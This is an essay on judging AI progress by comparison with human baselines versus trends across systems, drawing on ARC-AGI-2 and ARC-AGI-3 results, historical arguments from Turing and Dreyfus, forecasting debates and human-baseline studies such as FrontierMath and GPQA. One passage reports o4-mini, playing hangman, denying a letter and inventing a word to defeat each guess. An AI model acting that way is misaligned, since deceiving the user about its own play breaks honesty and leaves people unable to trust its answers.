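# Judging Early AI: Comparison with Human Ability or Measurement of Progress

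## Human baselines and trajectories: the two yardsticks

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems still in development in two main ways. They compare a system with capable humans on the same task to see how far it falls short, or with its predecessors to see how fast such systems are improving. The two comparisons often lead to different verdicts. In July 2026, after OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 took a test of small games with no instructions, the reviewer in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* marvelled at a score "at once so high and so low", since it was high compared with other AI systems' scores but low compared with people's.

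Both judgements usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers can give to one system after another. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test. A system's shortfall is how far its score falls below that baseline on a given date, so if people average 60% and a system gets 3%, the shortfall is 57 percentage points. A trajectory is how scores change across successive systems over time. Measuring it requires at least two scores, preferably many more, but no human baseline. Analysts usually plot it using the frontier, the best-performing systems available at each date.

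In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) think comparison with humans is critical for working out when AI can take over a task that people now do, and for telling policymakers and the public about risks. They also complain that what counts as "human level" varies with the benchmark and the people who took it. On trajectories, Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* argues that a higher percentage than last year's may be useful engineering, but isn't scientific progress until somebody finds out where the improvement came from.

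Progress can also no longer be tracked on a benchmark once it reaches saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another. Researchers then write a harder test, and Romero and colleagues point out that the old human baseline is not much use with the new one.

### One benchmark over eighteen months

Between March 2025 and September 2026, AI systems went from failing at ARC-AGI-2 to nearly saturating it. The test is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests which ordinary people find fairly easy and AI systems find hard. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to pick up any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In each puzzle, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2*, the solver sees typically two to five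 pairs of grids made up of coloured cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language and factual knowledge don't help. Counting, symmetry and a basic sense of what an object is are supposed to be enough.

One of the puzzles, e3721c99, contains coloured rectangles and other shapes, all with holes in them. The rectangles are a key. Each one gives the colour for every shape with the same number of holes, so if the rectangle with two holes is green, the shapes with two holes have to become green. No instruction mentions a key, so the solver has to notice it from the examples. On the test's launch page, ARC Prize (2025) reported that on puzzles like this, the AI systems of the time checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and even recognised which elements were connected,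 but never treated the symbols as standing for anything.

For the baseline, the foundation paid more than 400 members of the public to attempt puzzles in supervised sessions. Individuals averaged 60%, according to the launch page. The paper gives 62%, 66% and 75%, depending on which puzzles and what kind of attempt are counted, so the figure is no more precise than "about 60%". The launch page also lists 100% for a "human panel", which means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. The individual average is the more natural comparison for a single AI system.

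AI systems started close to zero. In the launch table of 24 March 2025, the winner of the previous year's competition scored 3%, OpenAI's o1-pro about 1% and its GPT-4.5 0.0%. The top AI score, about 4%, was an estimate for a preview version of o3, an OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in Chollet and colleagues' table dated 14 May 2025, which is three or four puzzles on a test of 120.

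Scores then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition, which closed that November, scored 24%. Outside the competition, where computing budgets were less restricted, the best score was about 54% at the turn of the year and 84.6% in February 2026. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, listed it at 95.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%, and three models from Anthropic, a rival company, between 89.2% and 90.4%. With five systems within six points of each other, the test can do little to distinguish them.

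These scores do not form a consistent series because both the harness and the elicitation varied from one ARC-AGI-2 score to the next. A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts, and limits on time and spending. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 1.9% at its low reasoning setting and 2.9% at medium. At high, o3 failed to answer so often that the foundation had results for only 15 of the 120 puzzles and left them off the leaderboard. Competition entries had to run offline on roughly $50 worth of computing. OpenAI's 95.0% is its model's highest score at any effort setting, either in the company's own research environment or through the interface it offers programmers.

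The test set-up can matter a great deal on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with a plain harness that lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. Within the plain harness, turning the effort from low to maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In an earlier case, the standard set-up discarded the oldest messages once a session passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol was losing what it had found out about each game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the fix, which was to let the model keep its reasoning and to condense old material instead of deleting it.

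Whether such repairs are fair is partly a matter of taste. François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test in 2019, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that testers may use general settings open to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

Differences in set-up probably do not explain the climb on ARC-AGI-2, though. At launch, ARC Prize guessed that the o3 preview might score as high as 15 to 20% with thousands of dollars spent on each puzzle. Even at the top of that range, the o3 of early 2025 would be 75 points behind the Astra of late 2026. Scores did rise, but their exact trajectory is uncertain.

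### What each reader would have said in May 2025

Judged by the human baseline, o3 fell 57 points short in May 2025 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ordinary people could solve in a couple of minutes. Yarrow Bouchard concluded in a 1 May post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, that the best models had far less than human-level general intelligence. This is hard to fault as a description of o3 on that date, at least if one accepts the test, because people could do the puzzles and the models could not. That remains true even though the foundation's choice of puzzles built in, to some extent, a starting score near zero. The foundation chose them partly because they were hard for the AI of the day, discarding every puzzle that an entrant had solved in the original 2020 competition and writing new ones around the known weaknesses of reasoning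 models.

On this benchmark, somebody watching the trajectory would have done no better. In the May table, the program that won the 2020 competition scored 1.6%, the 2024 winner scored 2.5%, and o3 scored 3.0%. That is a gain of 1.4 points in about five years, and at that rate scores would reach the human average in roughly two centuries.

The data could not support even that line. Chollet and colleagues warn that scores below 5% are mostly noise, and their own figures are consistent with this. o3-mini at its high setting scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May one, a change as large as the entire range of scores. A test on which every system fails almost everything can't register improvement, much like a saturated one.

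ARC-AGI-1 provided better evidence. The best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% by early 2024, while developers scaled up the underlying language models more than 10,000-fold. The 2024 competition raised it to 55.5%. Then, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the o3 preview had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. Someone who knew this history had reason to think that scores on such puzzles can barely change for years and then jump.

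That reason was ambiguous, however. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, the larger run cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, and the o3 released to customers scored only 53%. A cautious reader could attribute the jump to money and preparation, while a bolder one could predict that the methods behind it would get cheaper and spread to the harder test. That prediction fits what happened next, but the date couldn't be inferred from the ARC-AGI-1 scores.

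In May 2025, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was far below the human average and the trajectory was flat. The best score passed the human average within the next nine months, which neither yardstick had predicted. Bouchard used both, citing the low score and "slow (or non-existent) progress" on things people find easy, and expected models to be better in two years, "but only somewhat". However, the post doesn't predict when ARC-AGI-2 would be solved, and it states that solving it would not show general intelligence.

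### Three questions behind one score

Much of the disagreement over a number like 3% arises because people use it to answer different questions. They may want to know whether a system is reliable today, what such systems will do later, or whether they have the ability at all. An answer to one of these questions is often a poor answer to the others.

A current score is most useful for deciding whether to rely on a system today. Anyone who gave o3 one of these puzzles in May 2025 should have expected a wrong answer, and Astra's results sixteen months later don't change that. But the score has to come from conditions like the user's own. OpenAI notes that its research set-up may give somewhat different output from the ChatGPT that customers use, and the highest score across all effort settings is not what a person gets in ordinary use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*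 reports outside evaluators' objection that inflated laboratory figures and opaque testing obscure how reliable Astra is.

A single score below the human baseline is almost no help in predicting what later systems will do, since progress at 3% could be stalled or nine months from success. A forecast needs a trajectory, measured on a test sensitive enough to show one, and some reason to think that whatever drove it will continue. The time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, is an attempt at a measure that can show such a trajectory.

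Whether a system has an ability at all is the hardest of the three questions, because a score can understate or overstate ability. GPT-5.6 Sol looked far worse at unfamiliar games than it was while the harness kept deleting its memory. On ARC-AGI-1, the score erred in the other direction. The entries to the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, but mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, which Chollet and colleagues do not count as the kind of reasoning they set out to measure.

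An argument under Bouchard's post shows how easily the questions get confused. Bouchard had asked o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to think of a word for a game of hangman. It denied that the word contained a B and then revealed "butterfly". A second game went wrong in the same way. A commenter's first game went fine, but after more attempts and a request for a harder word, the model's visible reasoning showed that it had not chosen a word and was inventing one to defeat each guess. Bouchard replied that "knowing how" covers everything from doing a thing once to doing it every time. Someone who wants to rely on the model needs it to play correctly every time, while someone asking whether the ability exists may be satisfied with much less. Even so, a few good games would not show what the model is doing when it wins.

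Outperforming people on a test doesn't settle the question either. Astra completed 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person who finished them. ARC Prize, which built the test, calls this a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

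## What a shortfall and a trend can each prove

People inferred permanent limits from machines' shortfalls long before there were benchmarks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing went through the common objections to the idea that a machine could think. In one group of these, the objector grants everything that machines have done so far but says that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

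The objectors usually gave no reason, so Turing suggested one. A person sees thousands of machines over a lifetime. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for even a slightly different one. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like this. Turing compared this to English children who have met many people, all in England, and decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

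He also thought that many of the machines' limitations came from very small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could hold even a thousand digits were rare. He saw the complaint that a machine's behaviour lacked variety as just another way of saying that it couldn't store much. If he was right, the shortfall was real, but it was poor evidence of what machines with a million times the storage could do.

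Turing treated Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, in the same way. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed that her evidence gave no reason to think it could, but this lack of evidence did not prove the Engine incapable. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including any that could originate things.

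All this removes one argument that machines will never do these things, but it doesn't show that they some day will. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that he would not have spent so long on other people's fallacies if he had. Of the items on his list, more storage could plainly give a machine more varied behaviour, but it is less clear why it should make one fall in love.

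### The first-step fallacy

The opposite mistake starts from a success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), quotes a talk by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel about researchers who get a computer to do something new and then regard the rest as an exercise in technical skill. Written out, their reasoning is:

1. Until now, computers could not do this task at all.
2. A program now does a little of it.
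3. Getting from a little of it to all of it takes only more technical work.
4. So computers will do the task well.

Bar-Hillel rejected the third premise. He thought the step from not being able to do something to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. He meant this as a generalisation about AI and gave no measurements in the passage that Dreyfus quotes.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel's criticism of the researchers was too mild, because it still assumed that their work led towards the goal, however hard the remaining steps. He argued that nobody can claim even an easy first step without some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal, since the step might otherwise lead away from it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes his 2012 description of the fallacy as assuming a continuum with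 AI at the end of it, so that any improvement to a program counts as progress. She also reports a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to calling the first monkey to climb a tree progress towards a moon landing. The monkey is a few metres closer to the moon, but measuring its height more accurately wouldn't show whether climbing could get it there.

Dreyfus's example was a program Ross Quillian wrote in the 1960s, which represented the meanings of words by linking them to other words. It held definitions of 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky, one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, estimated that this amounted to a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. Dreyfus asked whether the stored data grew linearly or exponentially as Quillian added words. If each word added a fixed amount of data, a bigger computer would be enough, but if the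 total doubled every few words, no computer would be. Minsky conceded that nobody knew the answer, and he expected the programs of the time to bog down as their files of information grew. Quillian had concluded after two years that getting the program to learn meanings by reading text was much too difficult for the time.

I think the question about growth is Dreyfus's best contribution here, because it says what evidence would turn a first step into a forecast.

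He was less careful with the lack of an answer. Five years had passed without the promised general programs, and Dreyfus took this to suggest that people don't think by storing and retrieving isolated facts at all. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who wrote a friendly preface to the book, noticed the move: Dreyfus saw slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, where others might see the normal price of a very hard problem. (Dreyfus also counted computer chess among the failures, and Seymour Papert of MIT had already accused him of fallacies of his own in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).)

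Still, Dreyfus went beyond the bare induction that Turing complained of by proposing a mechanism for the limit. He argued that a program working from explicit facts has to find the relevant ones, which gets harder as the facts pile up, while a person sees at once what matters. This is a serious argument about programs like Quillian's, but it does not obviously apply to everything a digital computer can run. Dreyfus himself remarked that a program could simulate a large net of randomly connected neurons, and that this would be a different kind of program from the ones Minsky's school was writing. Today's language models are simulated neural networks, so applying his mechanism to them would require a separate argument.

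The missing premise can also get support. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which one source she cites called a step toward general intelligence. In a forum thread on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that it was misguided to deny this, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples. This is at least the kind of answer Dreyfus asked for, since it identifies a feature of GPT-3 that might carry over to other tasks, though it doesn't show how far.

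### Treating today's skills as fixed

Forecasters who have learned to distrust early progress can easily overcorrect. Michael Dickens describes the result in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, August 2026). People accept that AI will get better at what it already does, such as coding and research assistance, but assume that it won't learn to do what it is bad at now, such as strategic planning or physical work. Dickens points out that this assumption, which they consider cautious, is a strong prediction, and that the last few years provide evidence against it.

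His evidence is a list of skills that were missing or nearly useless five years earlier. In 2021, AI could not reliably do arithmetic, and it wrote only short snippets of code that a person had to check. By his account, it began to write code autonomously in 2025 and was settling century-old mathematical conjectures every week by the summer of 2026. He adds in a note that nearly all of these results were counterexamples, not positive proofs. Solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would also fit on this list.

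The practical advice is about projects that need both X and Y while AI is good only at X. Dickens is pessimistic about plans to spend several years building tools that use AI for X and leave Y to people, since the tools will probably be obsolete by the end and AI may well be doing Y. He recalls the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who worked hard to learn how to phrase requests so that a language model would do more for them than for other people. Within a few years the models needed no special phrasing.

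The list shows that a missing skill is weak evidence of a permanent gap. It is less useful for forecasting which skills will come next, and Dickens says he isn't strongly predicting that. He compiled it from skills that AI had already gained, so it leaves out any that developers tried and failed to teach. The examples also all involve working with symbols, in code or mathematics, so they offer little support for his remark that he wouldn't be surprised if robot electricians beat the best human ones by 2029.

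Dickens then predicts that we will have artificial general intelligence before long unless we hit a natural wall or deliberately stop, and he calls this an easy prediction to make. The prediction leaves open whether such a wall exists, which is what Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were asking.

### How hard it is to find the wall

Nicholas Carlini (2025) discusses whether AI progress will hit a wall in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, was once sure that language models would remain toys. Around 2021 he thought a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He writes that he was wrong, since such systems could.

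Carlini considers a version of the monkey analogy in which someone trying to reach the moon builds taller and taller towers, then switches to a hot air balloon and goes much higher, but can never get there. He replies that known physical laws stop towers and balloons, but nobody knows of such a law for language models. Models keep passing limits that people believed they couldn't. One proposed limit is that a model can't surpass its training data, but researchers have trained models on chess games by weak players and got stronger play than any of those games contained. Another is that a model does only a fixed amount of computation, which is true for each word it produces but not for an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now which achievement would change their mind.

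But a tower builder who had never heard of gravity would still have failed to reach the moon, so not knowing of a ceiling is only a reason to be unsure whether one exists. Carlini accepts this. He still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth in capability, though he admits he has no idea what, and he goes back and forth on who should bear the burden of proof. Normally it falls on the person who promises a machine that can do everything. But if a trend has held while inputs grew a millionfold, perhaps the person who says it won't hold for the next thousandfold should explain why.

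Even an existing model's limits are hard to establish. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on a system's capability. A failed task does not establish an upper bound, because the system might have succeeded with another prompt or a better harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol did once it stopped losing its memory between moves. In practice, people do treat failures as upper bounds. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how low scores on hard tests for a time let people argue that AI capabilities were below some level, but that evidence is disappearing as models saturate the tests. Even a sound upper bound on today's model would not apply to its successors, a difference Carlini describes as "can not" versus "currently do not".

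### Two invented systems

Suppose that system X scores 30 on a test and its successive versions gain 20 points a year, while system Y scores 50 and gains 2 points a year. The human baseline is 70. Someone who judges by the shortfall will prefer Y, which is 20 points below the baseline, compared with 40 for X. Someone who assumes both trends will continue will prefer X, which would overtake Y after about thirteen months and reach the baseline in two years, while Y would take ten.

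Now suppose X's method cannot score above 45. At a steady 20 points a year, X would reach that limit in nine months. It would never catch Y, let alone reach the human baseline.

Real systems seldom run into a ceiling at full speed, so a better model has the gains shrink as the room for improvement runs out. If the ceiling is C and the yearly gain is always proportional to the distance still to go, then X's score after t years is C − (C − 30)e^(−kt). Setting k to 20/(C − 30) makes X start out gaining at exactly 20 points a year, whatever the ceiling. The same starting score and the same starting speed then lead to very different places:

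| Assumption about X | Score after 3 months | Score after 1 year | Reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | 35.0 | 50.0 | after 2.0 years |
| Shrinking gains, ceiling 100 | 34.8 | 47.4 | after 3.0 years |
| Shrinking gains, ceiling 75 | 34.7 | 46.1 | after 4.9 years |
| Shrinking gains, ceiling 45 | 34.3 | 41.0 | never |

After three months, all four versions of X are within a point of each other, so nobody could tell them apart on a test with a few points of noise. They are easier to distinguish after a year, although the systems that arrive after three and five years are still only about a point apart. Estimates of the curve's shape and the height of its ceiling therefore have to rest mostly on knowledge of how the method works and where similar methods have stalled. Turing illustrated how little a record of outputs may reveal. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer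 that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another, and defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its outputs to predict the result for a new number.

METR, a research organisation, has fitted an exponential curve to its measurements of AI systems' time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the same data. Capabilities rise ever faster on the exponential curve up to 2029, where the forecast ends, while on the sigmoid they reach a plateau in the near future. The sigmoid had by far the lowest error of the three shapes the paper compared within its own model, but the paper warns that its curve and METR's are not directly comparable because they minimise different measures of error.

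I am more interested in how the plateau comes about. The paper splits progress into two parts, one from base models and one from training them to reason. It puts the start of the slowdown in base models just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning drove most of the improvement after that, and the paper predicts that its growth will soon slow too. By this account, one source of progress was already slowing when another took over, so the forecast of a plateau holds only if no third source appears. Similarly, a ceiling of 45 on X's method prevents X from succeeding only as long as its developers stick to that method.

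A trend also continues only if someone keeps paying for it. Carlini uses the American space programme as his example. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958, 1% in 1961 and 4% in 1965. Anyone extrapolating from those years would have expected a base on the moon. But by 1970 the share had halved. It never recovered, and after 1972 nobody walked on the moon for over fifty years, though it was still physically possible. Carlini sees a similar dependence on funding in language models. The most expensive training run went from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions in 2024, roughly a thousandfold increase, or four times as much every year. If X's gain of 20 points a year required spending to grow that fast, two more years at the same pace would require a budget sixteen times as large.

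He also suggested that GPT-4.5, released shortly before he wrote, might be a sign that brute force was reaching its limits, since it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so much over the following year that this one disappointing model now looks like poor evidence about the frontier.

### What it costs to be wrong

People who agree about all of this can still read X's record differently because they fear different mistakes. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan are unusually open about which mistakes they fear in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025. Cotra was then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton.

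Narayanan believes that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system that books travel or does the shopping has to learn from its failures in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and few people want to be test subjects. This is the kind of mechanism Carlini found missing, although it limits how fast AI progresses, not how far. Narayanan would find it "super convincing" evidence against his view if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra thinks that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work, in which case a system could become broadly capable inside an AI company before the public had much warning.

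Her worry is clearest in a hypothetical case in which a controlled trial in 2027 finds that an AI can talk random high school students through making smallpox. We might then wish that in 2025 we had restricted open models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Narayanan would rather screen the materials needed for synthesis, and he hopes that regular testing would show the danger building up. He could accept a pause under some conditions. But he doubts that future risks justify restricting open models now, and he expects governments to lose legitimacy quickly if they impose heavy measures against speculative dangers. He says that unless the measures are tied to something observable, the argument for them has the same structure as an argument for preparing at great cost for aliens who might land tomorrow.

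A rough calculation shows how much the costs matter. Call the cost of restricting too early 1. If acting too late would cost 50, then restriction is worthwhile as soon as the chance of being caught out passes 2%. If acting too late would cost 2, the chance has to pass 50%. Two people who both put it at 10% will do opposite things, and the first will want to know how fast X is rising while the second will want to see X do something dangerous first. (The numbers are invented, and Narayanan thinks that weighing costs and benefits leaves something out, since restrictions on freedom need a stronger justification than, say, paying for research.)

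None of this raises X's ceiling. An expensive house is no more likely to burn down than a cheap one, though its owner has more reason to buy insurance. People can easily mistake "we should prepare for X to reach 70" for "X will reach 70", or "we shouldn't restrict anything yet" for "X has stalled".

Cotra and Narayanan each use both yardsticks. Narayanan also wants to track trends, but in things like the balance between automated attack and defence in computer security, and he wants reliability measured separately from capability. Cotra attributes much of the unreliability to a shortfall in one or two abilities, such as noticing one's own errors. She thinks that if those reached human level, reliability might follow without years of practice on each job.

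AI has since improved faster than Cotra expected, at least in software. She published forecasts for 2026 that January, then revisited them ten months early in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) because her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. By then she was working at METR, whose tests she relied on. Narayanan could fairly answer that these are software and machine-learning tasks, and that his speed limit was about work such as handling weddings or legal clients, where errors have serious consequences and practice data are scarce.

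In 2025 Cotra and Narayanan agreed most readily on the least burdensome remedy, gathering more information. Cotra imagined outsiders seeing how AI companies use their own systems and finding those systems in charge of teams, procurement and large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also supported requiring companies to disclose how they use their own systems, which would restrict them far less than a ban on open models.

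## Studies that compare AI scores with human scores

The invented systems X and Y had a human baseline of exactly 70. A real baseline depends on who is tested and which questions they answer, and researchers have to find, pay and test those people. Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without.

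### How researchers make a human baseline

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find out how well people do on FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 mathematics questions. The easiest questions are at upper-undergraduate level, and the hardest are difficult even for Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains the choices behind the result, including those that didn't work out as planned.

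Epoch AI wanted exceptional mathematicians for its human comparison group, so it admitted people with PhDs and undergraduates with strong competition records. About forty people took part, mostly from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis. They formed eight teams of four or five, most of which were roughly half undergraduates and half experts. Epoch AI would have preferred teams made up only of experts, and no team had experts in all four advanced subjects.

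*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, took more care over who answered its questions. Nearly three-quarters of its recruits held doctorates, and the researchers matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the questions. A third came from the United States and 18% from Argentina.

These studies also set the conditions under which people answer. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but they were not allowed to use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. SciPredict's recruits answered each question, explained their reasoning and stated their confidence. They then repeated the process after reading background material, because the models also answered the questions with and without it.

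Pay affects how hard people try. The best three teams at MIT won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants got $150 each. The points system was an incentive too. Teams earned two points for an "advanced" question and one for a "general" one, plus an extra point for every subject in which they got at least one question right. But the baseline that Epoch AI published is the percentage of questions solved, which is not the score the teams were competing on.

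FrontierMath covers more fields than any one person can know. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it picked seven general questions that a clever undergraduate could follow and sixteen advanced ones in subjects the experts knew. It dropped an eighth general question because one of the participants had written it.

The average team solved 19% of the questions, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium effort setting, solved 22%. Counting every question that at least one team solved raises the human score to about 35%. Epoch AI considers the average a little low because no team had all the expertise it needed. It considers the 35% figure too generous because it gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model only one.

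Epoch AI also tried to extend the result to the whole benchmark, where research-level questions make up 40% of the total instead of 70%. Reweighting raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, although it had scored 19% when it took the full benchmark. The average team's reweighted score is therefore higher than o4-mini's actual score but lower than its reweighted one.

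Finally, these studies need to estimate how uncertain their scores are. On a test of 23 questions, the model beat the average team by less than one question. If those 23 were a random sample of similar questions, the model's five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%. Epoch AI calls the two results roughly on par, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

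Readers can only make such judgements if the baseline's makers publish the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and justify another point of reference.

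In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they based on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common. Citing this review, Romero and colleagues list recurrent faults, including small samples of whoever was easy to reach, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Epoch AI's competition had the first fault, and Epoch AI ran into something like the second when it tried to generalise to the full benchmark.

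The checklists that conferences give to authors are of limited help. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared the ACL and NeurIPS checklists with a list of 22 methodological concerns. The ACL checklist touches on eight and the NeurIPS one on six, while 14 appear in neither. Both checklists include questions about the instructions and pay that human participants received.

### One test, several human scores

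GPQA has several human baselines, which makes it useful for seeing how much the choice of people matters. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

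Most AI developers report scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond. It contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that its o1 model had beaten experts with PhDs whom the company had recruited to answer these questions. The website Human Progress quotes a press report that puts those experts just under 70%. OpenAI's table gives o1 77.3% and an early version, o1-preview, 73.3%. Whether o1-preview beat the experts depends on which experts:

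| Human reference | Score | Questions | o1-preview (73.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | All 448 | Above |
| Experts | 65% | All 448 | Above |
| Experts, without flawed questions | 74% | All 448, less the flawed ones | Just below |
| OpenAI's experts | Just under 70% | Diamond | Above |
| The expert checkers of each Diamond question | 100% by construction | Diamond | Below |

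Only the last two rows cover the questions that o1-preview answered. They also show the effect of selecting questions that experts got right. A question entered the Diamond set only if two experts answered it correctly, but a new group of experts missed about three in ten of the same questions. Some of the original correct answers may have been guesses, which are right a quarter of the time with four options. The new group may also have been less well matched to the questions. OpenAI describes them only as experts with PhDs, and a biologist is unlikely to do well on quantum mechanics. The match between expert and subject matters especially for o1, which scored 92.8% in physics but 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. We can't tell whether it beat chemists at chemistry without the chemists' own score. OpenAI warned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

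Much of this hardly matters for tracking progress. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and OpenAI's later models GPT-4o and o1 scored 50.6% and 77.3%. Moving the expert line from 65% to 74% changes which of two models crossed it first, but OpenAI announced both on the same day. The 100% line is different because no model can score above it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* now calls GPQA clearly saturated.

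### Averages, votes and the best individual

There is more than one way to turn the same people's answers into a score. Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions from *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning. They averaged 73.3%, but at least five of the eight chose the right answer on 94.0% of the questions. One of them scored 94.1% on questions in his own field. A model that scored 85% would be 11.7 points above the average chemist but 9 points below the group's majority vote.

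Voting helps because people make different mistakes. When two or three of the chemists missed a question, they usually picked different wrong options, so the wrong votes were split. If each chemist had an independent 73.3% chance of answering each question correctly, five or more would be right about 86% of the time. The real figure is higher, as one would expect if each chemist mostly missed questions outside their own specialty and the others got those questions right.

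Models gain less from a vote among their own repeated answers. OpenAI had each model answer each Diamond question 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised o1-preview's score from 73.3% to 78.3%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%. In biology, o1's most common answers scored slightly lower than its single answers. ChemExplain used different questions, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a model probably repeats most of its mistakes from one answer to the next.

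A model's single answer should therefore be compared with the average person's, and a vote among several of its answers with a vote among several people. *ChemExplain* avoids the problem by presenting the chemists' results as a guide to how hard and how answerable the questions are, rather than as a direct comparison with the models.

### When people disagree with the answer key

A baseline also depends on which answers count as right. In chemistry, the majority of experts nearly always agreed with the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on nine benchmarks about social and moral judgement, where people agreed with the key much less.

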